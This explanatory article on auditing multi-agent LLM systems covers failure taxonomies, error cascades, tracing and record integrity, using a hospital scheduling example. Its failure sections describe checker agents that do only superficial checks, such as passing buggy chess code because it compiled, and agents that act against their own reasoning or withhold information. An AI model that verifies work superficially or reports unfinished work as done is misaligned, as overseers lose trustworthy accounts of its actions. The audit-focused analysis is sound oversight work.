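# Auditing multi-agent LLM systems: failures, hidden coordination and the cost of oversight

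## What is compared, and what an audit is

A multi-agent LLM system is a group of AI agents, each running on a large language model (LLM), that exchange information or share resources while working on a task. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one that searches the web for users of the company's Claude models. Academics have proposed AI agents, alone and in groups, for disaster response, public health and social policy. Besides writing text, such systems send messages, book appointments and change files, and an organisation that runs one may later have to explain what it did and why. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles, 2026), a survey of AI agents for social good, suggests that complex multi-agent systems may be harder to audit than simpler software that only advises a person.

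### Models, agents and groups of agents

An LLM is a neural network that developers train on a very large body of text. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) explains that its core training task is to produce the most likely continuation of a text. The text it starts from is called the prompt. The model reads and writes in tokens, which are also the unit of billing. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token is about three-quarters of an English word. Many models produce a chain of thought, text in which they reason before they answer or act. OpenAI bills its customers for these reasoning tokens but does not show them as answer text, so a customer's own records may lack part of what the model produced.

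An agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it can call tools and act on the results. Anthropic uses nearly the same definition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines agents more narrowly, as systems that plan and act with little or no human oversight. The looser definition is more useful here because it includes systems that wait for a nurse's approval.

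In a tool call, the model's output names a tool, such as a web search or a booking system, and supplies the details of the request. The model does not execute the call itself. As *Deep Research of Deep Research* (2026) describes the loop, the surrounding program executes the call, adds the result to the text so far and runs the model again, until some stopping condition holds. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write one turn of the loop as three equations:

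αₜ = π(hₜ),  oₜ = E(αₜ),  hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, αₜ, oₜ)

Here hₜ is the agent's history at step t, π is the LLM's choice of an action αₜ, E is the environment, which returns an observation oₜ, and f adds the action and the observation to the history. The history matters most to an auditor, because it is what the agent had to go on when it chose. A single agent has one history. Five agents have five, and none of them sees the other four in full: Kim and colleagues point out that a multi-agent system has to compress the shared context into messages, and that the compression loses information. (An agent that checks its own work is still one agent on their definition.)

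A run is one execution of a system on one task, from instruction to final result. A trace is the record of a run, consisting of the messages, the tool calls and their results, and any saved reasoning. A transcript is the part of a trace that covers one agent.

Developers connect agents in several ways. In a chain, each agent hands its output to the next. Other systems have an orchestrator, an agent that divides the task and assigns the parts. In Anthropic's research system, for example, a lead agent makes a plan and starts three to five subagents that search in parallel. It reads what they return and starts more if it finds gaps. A separate agent then adds the citations. A peer network, or mesh, has no central agent, and any agent may delegate work to another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a failure in a mesh may pass through several delegations before it becomes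 visible.

The fourth arrangement is a shared workspace, which computer scientists call a blackboard. In a blackboard system, as *ARIADNE* (2026) defines it, agents interact indirectly, through a structured common space that accumulates partial results. In the version that *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) describes, the agents have no other channel and no memory of their own, and another LLM picks which agent goes next. Having the whole exchange in one place seems useful to an auditor, but the record can be incomplete. In the sample code of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, an agent has to give its name to write to the board but not to read from it, so unless a developer adds a log of reads, an auditor can see who posted a fact but not who relied on it. Real systems also mix these arrangements. Kim and colleagues, for example, tested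 a hybrid with an orchestrator whose agents also talk to one another.

### One hospital, two systems

A hospital, for example, might want fewer emergency readmissions in the month after discharge. In version A, it buys an advisory decision-support system, which is software that gives a person a score or recommendation and leaves the decision and the action to that person. The software scores each patient's risk of readmission, and a nurse decides who gets a follow-up call or an early clinic visit.

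In version B an orchestrator directs four agents. One reads and summarises the patient's record, one estimates the risk, one books the follow-up, and one writes to the patient.

Mökander and colleagues treat auditing as a systematic and independent way to gather evidence about what an entity is or does, weigh that evidence and report the result. They distinguish audits of the company that makes a model, of the model before release, and of the applications that others build on it. The hospital's system is an application, so an audit of it examines evidence about the system's behaviour to judge whether it met a stated standard and, if not, who or what was responsible.

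Suppose the tool in version A is the LACE index, a widely used score that adds up points for length of stay, acuity of the admission, other illnesses and recent emergency visits. The auditor can start by checking whether the tool received the right figures for this patient. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) adds two questions about groups of patients: whether staff measure each input the same way for everyone, and whether some groups have more gaps in their records.

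The auditor next checks the score. The same inputs always give the same number of points, so the auditor can recalculate it by hand and see whether it reaches 10, the usual threshold for high risk. The auditor should also ask whether the tool predicts the right thing. Readmission measures how much care people use, which depends on insurance, access and willingness to seek help as well as on need. This was marked as a concern for all four readmission models in the checklist's pilot.

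An auditor also needs to know whether the nurse saw the score before the patient went home, whether she followed it, and whether she responds to a high score in the same way for every kind of patient. If the hospital keeps no record of her decision, the audit will be incomplete, even if the software is simple. The outcome is easier to establish, provided that the auditor can also see admissions to other hospitals.

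Last, the auditor compares scores with outcomes over many patients. Suppose 1,000 patients go home and 120 come back within 30 days. If the tool flagged 80 of those 120 as high risk, it missed 40, so its false-negative rate is 40/120, or 33%. If it also flagged 132 of the other 880, its false-positive rate is 132/880, or 15%. The auditor calculates both rates for each group of patients.

In *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, Wang, Weiner and colleagues (2024) compared the tools' errors by race and income across 10.6 million discharges in Maryland and Florida. In both states the tools more often missed white and higher-income patients who were readmitted, and more often raised false alarms about Black and low-income patients. In Maryland, one of the tools, LACE, predicted a readmission rate of 18.6% for Black patients, against an observed 12.8%, and 12.9%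 for white patients, against an observed 11.1%. The researchers warn that such rates can detect a difference but cannot explain it, since a false alarm may mean wasted follow-up or may reflect gaps in care. The rates are also harder to interpret once a hospital acts on the scores, because a patient who stays well thanks to a nurse's call prompted by the tool counts as a false positive.

So auditing version A takes some work, but the auditor has a short list of things to examine, one calculation that anyone can repeat, and one person who made the decision.

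All of those questions also apply to version B, which raises several more. Suppose a patient receives a letter with the wrong clinic date, misses the appointment and is back in hospital a week later. The auditor needs to know whether the booking agent reserved the wrong day or the writing agent copied the right day wrongly. Or perhaps the first booking failed and the booking agent tried again, but the writing agent had already received the earlier date. The auditor also needs to check whether the agent that estimated the patient's risk received the record itself, or only a summary from which the first agent had left out a diagnosis. Other questions are exactly what instructions the orchestrator gave each agent, and whether anyone at the hospital approved the letter before it went out.

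The auditor also cannot settle these questions by running the system again. Anthropic reports that its agents make different decisions from one run to the next, even with identical prompts. When users complained that the agents were missing obvious information, its engineers could not tell until they added full tracing whether the cause was a bad query, a poor source or a broken tool. The audit of version B therefore depends heavily on what the hospital recorded at the time.

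### When a system is auditable

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability, the goal, means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and can assign responsibility for violations. A system has auditability if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for the auditor to do this. Auditing is reconstructing what happened from that evidence. A hospital could hire excellent auditors after the wrong letter and still not find out what happened, because the system had left them too little evidence.

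The paper defines "enough" by the verdict that an audit should deliver, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is an action, c is its context, ν is a finding on whether the action complied, r is the responsible party, and σ is the guarantee that protects the record. Each of the five elements requires one dimension of auditability.

| Dimension | The auditor's question | What version B would have to keep |
|---|---|---|
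| Action recoverability | What happened? | The call to the booking system, with the date requested and the date returned |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The failed first attempt, the retry and any approval |
| Policy checkability | Does the record settle whether the action complied? | A field for each letter that shows who approved it and when |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | The links from the letter back through the writing agent and the orchestrator to the person who started the run |
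| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Protection against later changes to the trace |

The third row needs an example. Suppose the hospital has a rule that a nurse must approve every letter before it goes out. An audit could find that the system obeyed the rule or that it broke it. Nian and colleagues add a third possible finding, that the record is not enough to tell. They prove that if a rule depends on a certain field and no relevant entry in the record contains that field, the rule is undecidable, no matter how many events the system logged. Ten thousand entries without an approval field would not show whether a nurse approved any letter. Even with the field, a blank may mean that nobody approved the letter or that nobody recorded the approval. The paper leaves this ambiguity as an open measurement problem.

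The rest depends on integrity, since a complete record is of little use if someone could have altered it unnoticed. The paper grades integrity in four levels, from weakest to strongest: no protection, logs that only allow additions, logs in which each entry carries a digital fingerprint of the one before, and entries with a digital signature that an outsider can verify.

The framework's proponents state its limits. The argument that there are exactly five dimensions is informal, and the paper sets no minimum score for each. The method for policies covers only rules that a machine can check against fields. It can check that a nurse approved the letter but not that the letter won't frighten the patient, and a hospital will care about both. As a list of what an auditor needs to find out, though, the framework is clear enough to apply to either version of the hospital's system. Version A can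 fail it too, for instance if nobody stores the score that the nurse saw.

### The claim and its parts

Nemkova and colleagues make their claim in three sentences, in a discussion of architecture and accountability. They write that complex multi-agent LLM systems may have more points of failure, coordination that is more opaque, and "higher barriers to auditing" than software that only gives advice. Complex systems may also need computing power and monitoring that "only well-resourced organizations can sustain". Simpler tools that support a person's decision may be "less expressive", but an institution may find them easier to audit, to maintain and to fit into the way it already works. Later in the paper, they narrow the point about resources to computing power, which community organisations may not have.

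Each of these claims contains a "may", and the survey did not test them. It covered 112 papers from 2015 to 2026, 14 of which it classed as work on multi-agent LLM systems. Two language models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, labelled each paper on eight points, such as its field, the type of agent, the degree of autonomy and the place it concerned. One of the three researchers also labelled 50 of the papers by hand. The labels are based on titles and abstracts, so, as the survey says, they are evidence of how researchers present their systems, not of what the systems did. None of the eight points covers the difficulty of an audit, the number of failures or the cost of monitoring. Only 5 of the 112 papers reported a deployment in the field, so most of the systems had no record of use to audit. The survey's main finding is that papers on institutions and social policy name a geographical setting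 far less often (13%) than papers on health or ecology (37% to 40%).

The two models agreed least about autonomy, with a kappa of 0.56 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Nemkova and colleagues take this as a sign that papers are vague about where the system's own action ends and a person's authorisation begins. This matters for the comparison because versions A and B differ on exactly that point.

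The claim also compares systems that differ in several ways at once. Version B has more agents than version A, but it also acts where version A only advises, and it uses language models where version A adds up points. The number of agents does not determine whether a system acts, since a single agent could read the record, book the visit and write the letter, and a group of agents could be limited to drafting a recommendation for the nurse. If version B proves harder to audit, the cause may be its freedom to act rather than the number of its agents, which would call for a different remedy. A fair test therefore needs comparisons with single agents as well as with advisory tools.

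The claim has five parts. More agents mean more places where something can go wrong, almost by definition, but one agent may also catch another's mistake, so the relevant measures are how often runs fail and how far an error spreads. A separate question is whether coordination is opaque, meaning that an auditor with the full trace can't tell why the agents together did what they did. Version B is not obviously worse in this respect, because its agents usually put their messages into words, while the nurse in version A may leave no trace of why she overruled a score. Researchers can measure how difficult an audit is when they already know the cause of a failure. They can count how often a human or machine auditor names the right agent and the right step, how long that takes, and how often the auditor raises a false alarm.

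Resources are measured by the computing, storage and staff time each run needs, compared with what a simpler system needs. Who can afford them is a separate question, because a high price doesn't rule out monitoring for an organisation that can buy it from someone else or share it. The word "only" makes this the hardest part of the claim to support, because a district hospital or small charity that maintained adequate monitoring of a complex multi-agent system on an ordinary budget would be evidence against it.

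## How failures arise and spread between agents

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces from seven open-source multi-agent systems and sorted the failures into 14 types. Their list, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), covers most of the ways version B of the hospital's system could go wrong.

### From a bad plan to a run that never ends

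A run can fail before most of the agents have started if the orchestrator divides the task badly. Suppose a patient needs a clinic visit and a blood test, but the orchestrator asks only for "a follow-up". The booking agent books the visit, the writing agent announces it correctly, and no agent arranges the blood test. Later agents seldom correct such a plan. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Barrak on a chain of planner, executor and critic. A flawed plan was the largest predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

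An orchestrator can also split a task that should have stayed whole. On Minecraft planning tasks, Kim and colleagues saw orchestrators assign one agent to look up a recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the object, even though the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. Systems with an orchestrator completed 28% of these tasks, while single agents with the same computing budget completed 57%.

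Failures also arise when agents leave information out of a handover. In a trace from Cemri and colleagues, an agent operating a phone app did not tell its supervisor agent what format usernames needed. The supervisor did not ask, and the logins kept failing. Reid and colleagues describe a company chatbot that asks a booking agent for flights to Sydney but leaves out the departure airport. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Reid and colleagues propose replacing free text with a form, so that the booking agent stops and asks when a field is empty. In version B, the booking system could put the clinic date straight into such a form, so the writing agent would not risk misreading it in a sentence.

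When a message contains a wrong statement, the next agent usually treats it as fact. If the first agent leaves heart failure out of its summary, the second estimates a low risk, the booking agent finds nothing urgent to book, and the patient gets a reassuring letter. Only the first agent made a mistake; the others worked properly with the information they had. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experimental case in which a chain of agents had to estimate a probability. The later agents gave a confident figure without checking whether the earlier agents' evidence had any substance. In another case, the agents criticised one another's answers, and the pressure to agree eliminated a correct minority view.

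Developers often add a checking agent to stop such errors. Cemri and colleagues found that many of these checkers did only superficial checks, even when told to be thorough. One system wrote a chess program that passed its reviews because the code compiled, although testing it against the rules of chess would have exposed the bugs. At the hospital, a checker like this would confirm that a letter contains a date without comparing the date with the booking.

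Other runs fail because the agents repeat steps they have already completed or do not recognise that the task is done. How often this happens depends heavily on the system's design. Cemri and colleagues ran the same model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, in two systems that write software. In ChatDev, agents in roles such as chief executive and programmer talk in pairs through each phase of the work. In MetaGPT, agents follow fixed procedures. The agents failed to recognise when to stop in 94 of 100 ChatDev traces, compared with 3 of 100 MetaGPT traces.

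Such failures also occur outside the laboratory. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 documented incidents with LLM agents in production, including runaway loops and unlimited retries. The catalogue covers LLM agents in general, not only groups of them. A cap on the number of rounds ends such a run, but it may leave the hospital with half-finished work, such as a booked appointment but no letter.

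### What the MAST traces contain

Six experts built the list by reading about 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each. They started without any categories, and each spent over 20 hours on the work. Three annotators then labelled 15 traces separately, five at a time, and after each round they discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, which is high, but it comes from a few traces and from people who had worked out the definitions together. On two systems that were not used to build the list, the kappa was 0.79.

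OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full set. On traces that experts had also labelled, it found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, and 83% of the failures it reported matched theirs. Most of the counts below come from o1's labels, which are good but contain a considerable number of errors.

| Category | Share of failures | Types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising the end of the task (12.4%), departing from the task's requirements (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), departing from the assigned role (1.5%) |
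| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting from the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
| Verification | 24% | Incorrect checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of all recorded failures, not of runs. The second category's name is a little misleading, because its largest type, a mismatch between reasoning and action, can occur in an agent that works alone. Withholding information, ignoring another agent and failing to ask for clarification together make up less than 10%. The collection contains no single agents for comparison, so it shows what goes wrong in multi-agent systems but not how much of it the extra agents cause.

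Cemri and colleagues found evidence that design matters by modifying ChatDev while keeping the same underlying model. The original system completed 8 of 32 programming tasks. It completed 11 with clearer role instructions and 13 with a loop that ended only when a senior agent judged the reviews satisfactory. Each change still left most of the tasks undone. They conjecture that better models alone will not remove all 14 types of failure, just as an organisation of capable people can fail if its structure is bad.

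The seven systems failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. These rates are out of date, since they come from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and they can't be used to rank the systems, because each faced different tasks. Kim and colleagues tested nine models, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their multi-agent systems failed on 52% to 63% of tasks on average, compared with 53% for single agents. Those averages include small, cheap models, and even the best of the nine date from 2025, so a system built on a current model may do considerably better.

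### When one organisation controls every agent

Gradient Institute, which the Australian government has funded to analyse these risks, argues that an organisation does not prevent most failures just by running all of its agents and controlling their instructions and permissions. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write that agents that are each safe can still form an unsafe system, and describe six ways in which such a system can fail.

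Cascading errors and communication failures also appear in MAST, as does what the 2025 report calls deficient theory of mind, in which an agent acts on wrong assumptions about what another agent knows or will do. MAST has no label for the remaining modes. In a monoculture collapse, agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. Conformity bias leads agents to reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently. Mixed motives arise when agents have different objectives. If the booking agent is told to keep clinics full and the risk agent is told to miss nobody, each may do well by its own measure while the most urgent patients wait. The 2025 report offers methods for analysing these failures but doesn't estimate how common they are.

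The institute's August 2026 report, for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reorganises the list, treating a shared model and a tendency to conform as risk factors and false consensus as the failure they produce. This distinction is useful because the hospital can find out before launch whether its agents share a model, but can observe false consensus only in a running system. The report also identifies a gap in verification, where each agent's part passes its own check but nobody compares the final output with the original task.

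Reid and colleagues also spoke to companies, among them insurers, online marketplaces and suppliers of agents, and found that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare in mid-2026. Coding tools that start several worker agents were the main exception. The customer-facing systems they heard about often run only one agent at a time, and each agent passes the whole original context to the next, so there is little chance of misunderstanding. Failure rates from research systems with long conversations between agents may therefore be a poor guide to these deployments.

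The list of failures changes again when agents belong to different parties. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) considers agents that each keep a private context. Repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations, which made up about a fifth of the failures in MAST, do not arise there because they require a shared process. New failures appear, such as agents never discovering a capability that another agent has.

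### The arithmetic and its assumptions

If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability r, all n steps succeed with probability rⁿ. When r is 95%, all steps succeed 77% of the time in a five-step task and 36% of the time in a twenty-step task.

If a check after each step catches and corrects 80% of errors, the chance that a step leaves an error behind falls from 5% to 0.05 × 0.2 = 1%. The chance of finishing five steps without an error then rises to 0.99⁵ ≈ 95%, and for twenty steps it rises to 82%. This assumes that the check never damages correct work.

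*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) states the same idea as an amplification factor, the system's probability of failure divided by that of one agent on one part of the task. If n agents work on separate parts, each part goes wrong with probability p, and a single surviving error spoils the result, the factor is

A = [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] / p,

which is never more than n. With five agents and p = 5%, A is 4.5. A hub that detects a share d of the errors, and corrects them, reduces p in the numerator to p(1 − d). With d = 80%, the factor falls to just under 1, so the five agents together fail about as often as one agent did on its own part.

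A single agent that takes the same five steps also succeeds 77% of the time. Using several agents adds handovers, and if each of the four handovers in a chain of five agents succeeds 99% of the time, the overall success rate drops to 74%.

The number of possible channels grows faster than the number of agents. With n agents there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five agents have 10 possible channels and twenty have 190. Not every system uses all of them. An orchestrator with nineteen subagents needs only 19 channels if the subagents do not exchange messages directly.

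The weakest assumption is that agents' errors are independent. It fails in any chain where one agent's output is the next one's input, because an agent that is right 95% of the time with a good summary may be wrong nearly every time with a bad one. It also fails when agents share a model, since an unusual patient record that misleads one of them is likely to mislead the rest. Reid and colleagues cite a different Kim and colleagues, who compared more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If a question had three equally likely wrong answers, they would agree 33% of the time by chance. Two copies of one model presumably agree more often than two different models.

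A chain of agents can succeed more often when its steps share errors. If each of five steps fails on 5% of patients, 95% of runs succeed when the steps all fail on the same patients, and 75% succeed when no two steps fail on the same patient. But shared errors can make checking less reliable, because a checker built on the same model may miss exactly the errors that the other agents make. A catch rate of 80%, measured on other kinds of errors, would then greatly overstate how many of these errors the checker catches.

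### How the arrangement changes the spread

Kim and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison of agent arrangements. They gave a single agent and four kinds of multi-agent system the same prompts, tools and computing budget, and tested each with nine models on six sets of tasks, from financial analysis to software repair. One model was missing from two of the sets, leaving 260 configurations.

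In the independent arrangement, agents worked separately and the system joined their answers without comparing them. In the peer arrangement, agents debated in rounds. In the centralised arrangement, an orchestrator directed the agents and checked their work. The hybrid arrangement kept the orchestrator and also let agents communicate directly with each other.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Failures relative to a single agent | Amplification in the trace | Numerical errors | Coordination errors |
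|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 20.9–24.1% | none |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 | 23.2% | 0% |
| Peer debate | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 | 18.3% | 3.2% |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 | 18.3% | 1.8% |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 | 26.4% | 12.4% |

The figure of 17.2 for independent agents is an estimate, from the tokens in the traces, of the extra work that coordination failures create. It does not mean that these agents fail 17 times as often as single agents, which already failed on 53% of the tasks, so no system could have failed even twice as often. The ratio of failed tasks, calculated in the table from the average success rates, ranges from 0.98 to 1.18, and Kim and colleagues put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. In their statistical model, amplification in the trace had no significant effect on success (p = 0.66), and they attribute the differences between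 arrangements mainly to efficiency and overhead.

Agents working alone left out something already established at a rate of 15.8% to 25.2%. The rate fell to 8.3% with an orchestrator and 11.2% with peer debate, but stayed at 24.1% when multiple agents worked without comparing answers. Arrangements with some form of cross-checking reduced factual errors by 22.7% on average. The hybrid arrangement, which had the most communication, also had by far the most coordination errors.

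Fewer factual errors did not, on average, mean more completed tasks. Because the token budget was fixed, messages between agents left fewer tokens for the task itself. Exchanging messages helped when the work divided naturally. On financial analysis, centralised systems completed 63% of the tasks, compared with 35% for single agents.

An orchestrator is not always a barrier to errors, however. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models the spread of a false claim in the way that epidemiologists model an infection:

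s(t+1) ≈ ((1 − δ)I + βA) s(t)

Here s(t) lists how likely each agent is to hold the error at round t, A records which agents send messages to which, β is the rate at which an error passes along a link, δ is the rate at which agents drop it, and I is the identity matrix. The error grows at first if βρ(A) > δ, where ρ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of A and measures how strongly the links connect the agents. For a hub with two-way links to four other agents, ρ(A) is 2, so an error spreads if β is more than half of δ. In the accompanying experiments, errors reached nearly all the agents quickly in hub-based and densely connected systems, and more slowly in decentralised ones.

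*From Spark to Fire* and Kim and colleagues measured different things, which is why their results seem to conflict. *From Spark to Fire* counts how many agents hold the error. Kim and colleagues counted errors in the work and tasks completed, in systems whose orchestrator compared the agents' answers before combining them. A hub that checks its agents' answers can stop an error from any of them, but if it accepts the error, it can pass it on to all of them. For the hospital, how well the orchestrator checks the agents' work probably matters more than whether there is an orchestrator.

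### Fewer failures, and failures that are harder to see

Engineers can also add agents to make a system more reliable. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) relies on redundancy and consensus rather than better individual agents. In theory, this greatly reduces errors when the agents' mistakes are independent. If five such agents answer a yes-or-no question and each is wrong 5% of the time, the majority is wrong only 0.12% of the time. But if all five share a model that consistently fails on one case in a hundred, the majority is wrong at least 1% of the time, more than eight times as often.

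Cross-checking also has some support in practice. Cemri and colleagues found that systems with explicit checkers, such as MetaGPT and ChatDev, generally had fewer failures in total, despite the checkers' faults. So a system can fail less often even if it has more points of failure. Reid and colleagues suggest using different models and prompts, and adding an agent whose job is to disagree.

Some failures are easier for an auditor to see than others. *MASLab* (2025) reports on AgentVerse, a system that begins by asking a model to list, in a fixed format, the agents it needs. With a small model, badly formatted answers caused more than half of the failures on two of three tests. These failures are frequent but easy to find, because the run ends without an answer and the log contains an error. The handover forms that Reid and colleagues recommend can fail in the same way. But when a free-text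 summary omits a diagnosis, the log contains no error, the run continues, and every later message looks normal.

False consensus is also hard to see, because five agents that share a mistake leave much the same trace as five agents that are right. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lets a failed run carry several labels, because several causes may interact. Some faults do no harm at the time. Cemri and colleagues found missing and incorrect checks in both successful and failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT, so an auditor who examined only the failed runs would underestimate how often these faults occur.

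## What must be recorded to reconstruct a run

When a summary omits a diagnosis and the log looks normal, an auditor can find the omission only by comparing what the first agent read with what it passed on, so the hospital must have kept both. Nian and colleagues distinguish between covering an action and making it recoverable. A log that records a database call without the query and the answer covers the call, but nobody can reconstruct from it what the agent learned.

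### What a usable trace contains

In version B of the hospital's system, the auditor of the wrong letter would need eight kinds of record.

| Record | What the auditor cannot settle without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version behind each answer | Whether the provider changed the model after the hospital tested it |
| Instructions to each agent | Whether an agent departed from its instructions or followed bad ones |
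| Each message, with its sender and all receivers | Which agents had the right date |
| Tool calls, with the details sent and the results | Whether the booking system or the booking agent made the mistake |
| Reads and writes of shared data | Which version of the date the writing agent saw |
| Permissions at the time | Whether the booking agent had the authority to move the appointment |
| Human approvals | Whether the nurse approved this letter or an earlier draft |
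| Order of events | Whether the letter went out before or after the rebooking |

Some of these records need extra detail. A customer may request a model by a general name, such as "gpt-4", and receive an answer from a particular version, such as "gpt-4-0613", so the trace needs both names. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that a system can use one approval several times when agents retry a step or resume after a crash, so approvals need a counter. Without one, the nurse might approve one letter and the patient might receive two. Timestamps may not establish the order of events, because the clocks on two servers can differ by more than the time between two steps. Recording both the sending and the receipt of each message helps, since the sending must come first.

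Many existing logs lack this information. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which Kekatos and colleagues used a program to check stored agent logs against rules about sequences of actions. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. General rules caught most of the attacks but also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs, because the program could not determine whether anyone had authorised a risky action.

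### Following one run through several agents

Even complete records are hard to use if nobody can tell which ones belong together. Engineers of large websites had this problem long before LLMs. Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues (2010), in *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure*, described Google's solution for services whose parts may come from different teams and run on many thousands of machines.

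In distributed tracing, each timed step of a run is called a span. The first component creates an identifier for the run and sends it with every request, along with the identifier of its current span. The component that receives the request records its work as a new span, lists the sender's span as the parent, and passes on the run identifier with its own span's identifier. Afterwards, software uses the parent links to arrange the run's spans in a tree. On the web, a standard header called traceparent carries the identifiers, as *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026) explains.

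According to the Dapper paper, Google kept the overhead low partly by sampling, or recording only some of the requests. That is enough to find a slow service, but a hospital that recorded one run in a hundred would probably have no trace of the run that produced the wrong letter.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for this kind of record, now covers agents. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* require every agent span to record the type of operation and the name of the model provider. Spans should also include the agent's name, identifier and version where available, but developers have to opt in to recording the instructions and the chat history. With the default settings, the hospital might be able to show that the writing agent ran for nine seconds and produced 180 tokens, but not which date it had read. The conventions still had the status "Development" in late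 2026, so the fields may change.

Developers also have to pass the identifiers from agent to agent. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five agents that each write their own log, so following a request requires joining the logs. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that records each handover as two linked spans, one for sending and one for receiving.

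A complete trace of the wrong letter might look like this:

| Step | Parent | Time | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 09:00:00 | The orchestrator starts the run |
| 2 | 1 | 09:00:02 | The orchestrator starts the booking agent |
| 3 | 2 | 09:00:10 | The booking agent reserves 12 March and writes the date to a shared file |
| 4 | 1 | 09:00:12 | The orchestrator starts the writing agent |
| 5 | 4 | 09:00:15 | The writing agent reads 12 March from the file |
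| 6 | 2 | 09:00:18 | The reservation fails, and the booking agent books 19 March and corrects the file |
| 7 | 4 | 09:00:30 | The writing agent sends a letter that gives 12 March |

The cause is clear: the orchestrator started the writing agent before the booking was final. The remedy is to make the writing agent wait.

Without step 5, the auditor would find 19 March in the file and 12 March in the letter, but could not tell whether the writing agent read the file too early or read the right date and wrote the wrong one. Making the agent wait would not help in the second case.

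Suppose instead that the log includes step 5 but doesn't record step 4's parent. The auditor then can't tell whether the orchestrator started the writing agent too soon or the booking agent started it as soon as it had a reservation. If step 4 also lacks the run identifier, and the hospital discharged 200 patients that morning, the auditor may not know which patient the step concerned.

Some settings can cut a trace short. *Traccia* (2026) describes a platform that by default allows only ten levels of nested steps, to guard against endless loops, so a long chain of delegations could exceed the limit.

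A span also records only what the software reports. If the trace lists the letter as sent at step 7, the agent may only have asked the mail service to send it. *ExecWeave* (2026) therefore proposes a second observer in the operating system, which records a tool's effects even when the tool's developers have added no tracing. The hospital could do something equivalent by comparing the trace with the mail service's own records.

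### Why running the system again is not enough

An auditor who repeats a run to fill gaps in the trace may get different decisions from the same prompts. Some providers let customers set a seed, a number that controls the random choices, but according to OpenTelemetry, reusing a seed only makes the same result more likely.

According to Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, an exact repeat requires the same model weights, the same tool versions, a fixed seed for the simulated environment and a server that handles one replay at a time. When a server processes several requests together, the order in which it adds numbers can change, which changes the rounding errors. A hospital that rents a model over the internet controls almost none of this. It can repeat the run many times and report how often the wrong date appears. That is evidence of what the system tends to do, but it doesn't establish what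 the system did that morning.

The agents' environment also changes between the run and the audit. The clinic's calendar has different free slots, and the patient's record has new entries. If the provider has withdrawn the model, the auditor has to use another one. To deal with the calendar changes, the auditor can give the agents recorded tool results instead of live data, but this again depends on a good trace.

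Even the full text of a request may not determine the answer. Servers store intermediate calculations, known as the KV cache, so that a model doesn't have to process the same text twice. *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, which Shah and Kathrotia cite, studied cases where an agent abandons a line of work but the server keeps the calculations. These calculations changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the abandoned text was no longer in the request. An auditor who repeated such a request on a fresh server could get a different answer and wrongly conclude that the original was a random error. The risk is mainly in servers that keep a session open over many turns.

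### Protecting the record, and what it costs

If the hospital and the supplier of its agents disagree about who is to blame, each may suspect the other of editing the log. A chain of digital fingerprints exposes later edits, but not entries that were false when first recorded. An operator who controls the whole log could also alter an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint. A signature, or a copy of the latest fingerprint held by someone else, protects against this kind of edit.

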